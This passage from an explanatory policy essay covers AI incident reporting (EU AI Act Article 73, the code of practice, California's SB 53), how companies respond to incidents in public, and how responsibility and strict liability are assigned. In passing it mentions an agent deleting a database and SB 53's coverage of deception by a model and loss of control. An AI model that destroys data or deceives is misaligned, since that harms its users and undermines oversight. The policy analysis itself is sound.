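| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | A short, plain description |

Article 73 has little practical effect yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. That should also delay reports under Article 73, which apply only to high-risk systems. Once the duty applies, a provider must tell the authorities before investigating an incident in any way that alters the system and could affect later study of its causes. This should help preserve evidence that a hasty rollback could destroy.

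The code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet duties that have applied since August 2025. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft called for root-cause analysis without explaining how to do one. The final version, published in July 2025, is a little more specific. It says a report should describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including inputs and failed safeguards. This works better when an agent deletes a database than when a user becomes dependent over months, because in the second case there may be no single output to describe.

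Sidhu and colleagues found that reporting templates differ in how finely they classify causes at the outset. The European Commission's template starts with open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes to the final report. The OECD's framework separates direct causes from contributing factors from the start, and has categories for over-reliance, misuse and human error. An early form with many categories may push a company to choose a cause before it has evidence, while open questions may produce vague answers.

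California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but few of the incidents described so far would have to be reported under it. The law covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, harm on a catastrophic scale, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would normally not be covered. The reports California does receive are exempt from its public-records law, so they will not fill the gaps in public incident databases.

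### How companies respond in public

Companies rarely explain AI incidents unless they are required to. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the developer or deployer. Only five were official statements that a company made on its own initiative. Most of the others recorded what victims, parents or lawmakers had done, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist.

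Those replies often shifted the blame. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented AI authors, said a contractor had assured it that humans wrote them. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said customers could adapt the model to their own practice. Either explanation could be true. Both companies attributed the problem to their relationship with another organisation, where their own responsibility was hardest to establish.

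A single company both developed and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of the 48 incidents with tagged responses, even though nobody else can take the blame in such cases. That is 16 incidents where about 22 would be proportionate, a gap that chance could explain. The difference is much larger, and in the opposite direction, for incidents where nobody knows who developed or deployed the system. These incidents, mostly deepfakes, are 9% of the database but 29% of those with responses, and the responses came from victims and the public.

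The study measures what editors found and tagged, so it probably misses statements on companies' own websites. Its data end in March 2025, before OpenAI and Anthropic published their detailed postmortems. Richards and colleagues found that large technology companies engaged more seriously when a regulator had authority over the harm. Detroit police changed their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

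### Crumple zones, many hands and a single payer

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. Elish names this misplaced blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator, in this comparison, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers.

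The criminal case after the Tempe crash partly fits Elish's account of operators who are blamed despite having little control. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They later charged the supervisor, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. But unlike Elish's typical operator, the supervisor did have control. Elish's account better fits Uber's earlier decision to leave one person to stay alert alone. The public does not always blame the operator, either. Richards and colleagues found journalists who blamed Tesla rather than the driver when a car on Autopilot hit a parked police car.

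Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described almost the opposite problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people and organisations contribute to a computer system, each can blame the others, and nobody answers for the result. She calls this the problem of "many hands". A leading example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987 through a combination of software errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of complaints. Richards and colleagues add that some contributors can hide others, as when a social network lets people post deepfakes anonymously.

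Strict liability can avoid both problems because the law settles in advance who pays. Nissenbaum supported it for this reason, but insisted that paying compensation is not the same as being accountable. In the EU directive's preamble, legislators call liability without fault the "sole means of adequately addressing the problem of fair apportionment of risk" in modern production. Unlike a patient given a tenfold overdose, a manufacturer can insure itself and spread the cost across its customers.

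Whoever has to pay for the harm has a reason to fund the cheapest repair, even if someone else has to carry it out. The usual objection to making one party pay is that everyone else then has less reason to be careful. In the hospital example, the developer would owe $1.2 million a year for 600 harmful errors, while the pharmacist's inattention would cost the hospital nothing. But the developer would then gain by paying the hospital $50,000 to plant known errors in the queue, because this would save the developer $1 million.

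Liability leads to the better fix only if the developer knows why the harm rose. If the developer sees only the individual files, it may spend $5 million on retraining instead. Strict liability spares the victim from untangling the causes, but someone still has to do so to prevent the next case. US transport law gives that job to the National Transportation Safety Board and leaves the courts to decide who pays.
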